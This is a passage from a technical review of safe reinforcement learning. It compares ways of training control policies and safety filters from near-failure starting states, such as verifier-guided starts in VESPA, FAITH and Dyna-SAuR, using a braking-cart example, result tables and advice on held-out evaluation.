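Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) offer a possible reason in *Explore-Go*. In their example, an agent has to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid. Each of four training tasks has its own starting position and background colour, so on the shortest paths the colour alone determines the right move. An agent that learns this shortcut fails when the colour is new. If the agent trains from many positions under every colour, colour no longer determines the right move. In their test, an agent trained this way coped with new colours, while ordinary PPO did not. A cart behind a cautious filter could learn a similar shortcut. It is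 always slow near the wall, so its policy might choose how hard to brake from the distance alone. With a few fast starts at different distances, distance alone would no longer determine how hard to brake, and the policy might brake better at speeds it had never practised.

STA itself would not help the gentle cart policy much, because STA's saved states would all come from filtered runs, which never reach the state of 1.2 m at 2 m/s.

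### Starts from a verifier

Some failures are too rare to find with any practical number of random starts. König and colleagues found a cart-and-pole policy that had a near-perfect score and broke the rules from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts. A test of a million random episodes would have an 89% chance of missing the problem.

Their method, VESPA, gets its training starts from a verifier. It works on decision trees, which choose actions by a series of threshold tests and are easier to verify than neural networks. Each round has four steps:

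1. The verifier calculates which states the policy can reach at each time step, until part of that set breaks a rule.
2. It takes the violating part and runs the dynamics backwards for a fixed number of steps. This gives a region of earlier states that lead to the violation.
3. The policy trains on episodes that begin in one of these regions with probability *p* and from the ordinary start distribution otherwise. Every region is equally likely, whatever its size.
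4. The verifier checks the new policy, which replaces the old one only if it passes a comparison of the proofs.

The number of backward steps determines whether the policy can still avoid the failure from the new starting state. The gentle cart policy hits the wall when it starts 1.4 m away at 1.8 m/s. Starting it 0.2 seconds before the impact would be useless, because the cart becomes irrecoverable about 0.27 seconds before it. One second before the impact, the cart is 1.16 m from the wall at 1.66 m/s. Braking at 1.2 m/s² would still save it, so the policy can learn from that start.

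König and colleagues also ran the whole loop with *p* = 0, which keeps the extra training but uses only ordinary starts. This control isolates the effect of the starts better than any other experiment here.

| Task and measure | Before | Ordinary starts only | Half from the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole: average steps proved safe, out of 200 | 63.8 | At least 85.2 | At least 92.7 |
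| Cart and pole: average return, at most 500 | 496 | 477 | 423 |
| Mountain car: policies with a full proof, out of 60 | 0 | 46 | 53 |
| Mountain car: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On the cart and pole, extra training alone accounts for about 21 of the 29 steps gained. The verifier's starting states mainly sped up progress, since two rounds with them matched ten rounds without. When the verifier ran out of memory, the run was counted only as far as the proof had got. This happened in 40 of the 48 runs that used the verifier's starting states and in 26 of the 48 that did not, so the final advantage of using them may be larger than the table shows.

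The mountain car result is weaker evidence about missing states. A weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and a successful proof shows that it always arrives within 200 steps. The verifier traced each failure back all 200 steps, so all the regions it found lay within the ordinary start range. Training therefore gave difficult starts more weight but added no new ones. The difference between 53 and 46 could also be due to chance. Among matched pairs of runs, 11 yielded a proof only with the verifier's starts and 4 only with the ordinary starts. If there were no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

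### When the filter learns instead of the policy

Data from near the boundary can also train the filter. *FAITH* describes a system in which a safety critic predicts the worst harm that will follow an action, a backup policy is trained to choose the least harmful action, and a filter network corrects proposed actions. All three learn from a store of older unsafe and near-boundary transitions, along with runs in which the backup policy took control. The task policy learns only from new filtered runs.

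Replacing the backup policy's runs with ordinary filtered runs reduced the share of safe episodes from 100% to 83.9% in a braking task much like the cart's, and from 100% to 97.7% with a simulated car. The filter was on in both tests. The tests also don't show how much the old transitions contribute, because the store kept them in both versions.

Another experiment shows that the safety came from the filter. The researchers froze the finished filter and trained a new task policy behind it. This pair was safe in 99.98% of episodes in the braking task and in every episode with the car, although the new policy had played no part in training the filter. In the braking task, the reward is highest outside the permitted range, so the task policy has a constant incentive to propose actions that leave it.

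With the filter on, a simulated humanoid stayed out of protected areas in 99.95% of walking tests. A separately trained policy with no filter did so in 80.4%, so that figure does not show how the filtered task policy would behave without its filter.

Eisele and colleagues choose the starting states for their filter's training more deliberately. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, learns a model of the system and trains the filter inside it. For a cart-and-pole task, 5% of the filter's practice runs begin from ordinary starting states, 30% from states 10 to 50 steps before a failure, and 65% from states in runs where the policy earned high returns. The last group discourages the filter from intervening needlessly where the policy is doing well. After each evaluation of the filter, the algorithm adds new starting states from the latest runs. When the researchers used only ordinary starting states, the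 system had more failures during training and slightly lower returns.

The task policy never trains from the stored states that precede failures. It trains with the filter on and is penalized when the filter corrects it, which may teach it to avoid some of the actions the filter would correct. As the filter improves, though, the policy experiences fewer failures of its own, so a better filter could leave it less prepared to act without one. Neither study tested its task policy with the filter off.

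| Study | Source of the extra states | What learns from them | Did the policy train behind a filter? | Was there a test without one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadipudi and colleagues | Recorded, disturbed and synthetic states | Task policy | Yes | Yes |
| Lan and colleagues | The agent's own history | Task policy | No | Yes |
| König and colleagues | Regions that lead to violations | Task policy | No | Yes |
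| *FAITH* | Old transitions and backup runs | Safety critic, backup policy and filter | Yes | No |
| Eisele and colleagues | States before failures and from high-return runs | Filter | Yes | No |

A better filter helps the bare policy only if the policy learns from it, for example by copying the filter's corrections at the stored states.

### What the extra training costs

STA and VESPA need a simulator that can start from any chosen state. A real humanoid cannot begin an episode halfway through a stumble. Weltevrede and colleagues avoid such resets by beginning each episode with exploration of random length. The policy then takes over from the state the agent has reached, and PPO trains only on the steps after that. On a real machine, a filter could stay on during the exploration, but the policy would then take over only in states that the filter allows.

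Learning the consequences of unsafe actions also requires violations, or a penalty that stands in for them. In VESPA's cart-and-pole training, an episode ends at the first unsafe state with a penalty of 100 points. This is harmless in simulation if the simulator is accurate near the boundary. In Dyna-SAuR, most of the dangerous training happens inside a learned model, which must first be built from real data. The researchers collected this data without safety constraints, using 30,000 steps for the cart and pole and four million for a two-legged walker.

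Performance from ordinary starts can also fall. VESPA's average return on the cart and pole dropped from 496 to 423. König and colleagues suggest this happened because the fine-tuning episodes stopped at 200 steps, while the return was counted over up to 500. The median was still 492, so most policies lost little, and large losses in a few pulled the average down.

Training on missing states can make a policy fail more often from ordinary starts even if its return doesn't change. Humanoid agents that trained on states from sixteen other agents earned as much as before from ordinary starts, but their failure rate there rose from 0.6% to 2.7%. A designer should repeat the nominal violation test after this kind of training. If near-boundary starts make up half of training but 1% of actual use, training may improve recovery near the boundary while making ordinary runs worse.

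### Holding out start regions

A policy trained on a set of dangerous starting states will usually do well when tested on the same set. The humanoid that practised on one other agent's states might have looked much improved if tested only on those states, but it failed more often on the remaining agents' states.

The tester should withhold a whole region of starts from training, such as every cart start with a margin below 0.3 m and a speed between 1.4 and 1.6 m/s. A random split is not enough because it can put nearly identical starts in both sets, such as 1.05 m at 2.00 m/s in the training set and 1.06 m at 1.99 m/s in the test set.

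Training episodes can still pass through that region. Full braking leaves the cart's margin *h* unchanged, so a cart that brakes fully from 2 m/s with a margin of 0.1 m still has that margin when it slows to 1.5 m/s. The simulator can stop training episodes at the edge of the region and treat the stop as a time limit instead of a failure. Otherwise, the tester should at least report how many training steps fell inside it.

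Withholding a region in the middle of the speed range tests whether the policy can fill a gap between speeds it was trained on. Withholding everything above 1.6 m/s is a harder test, and closer to what happens when a filter has kept the policy slow near the wall. With more complicated systems, it may be easier to withhold a whole source of starting states, such as one stranger, one direction of push or one arrangement of obstacles. Gadipudi and colleagues scored proposed actions on their own training mixture, so their tests on larger teams are more informative about new situations. In those tests, a policy trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight.

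The held-out starts must also not be used to choose settings. Lan and colleagues used different STA settings for the hopper and the humanoid. After taking over from other SAC agents, the hopper failed 9.8% of the time with the chosen setting and between 14.1% and 23.6% of the time with three alternatives, on states from the same agents. If those results guided the choice, the 9.8% is probably somewhat too low. König and colleagues tuned their method on a separate group of policies and left those out of the results. Their proofs also need no held-out starts, because each one covers every ordinary start, within the limits of the model and the 200 steps.

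If the cart's collision rate falls as much for starts in the withheld region as for starts in the training regions, the policy has probably learned to brake harder at higher speeds. If it falls only for starts in the training regions, the next search is likely to find new failures close to the old ones.
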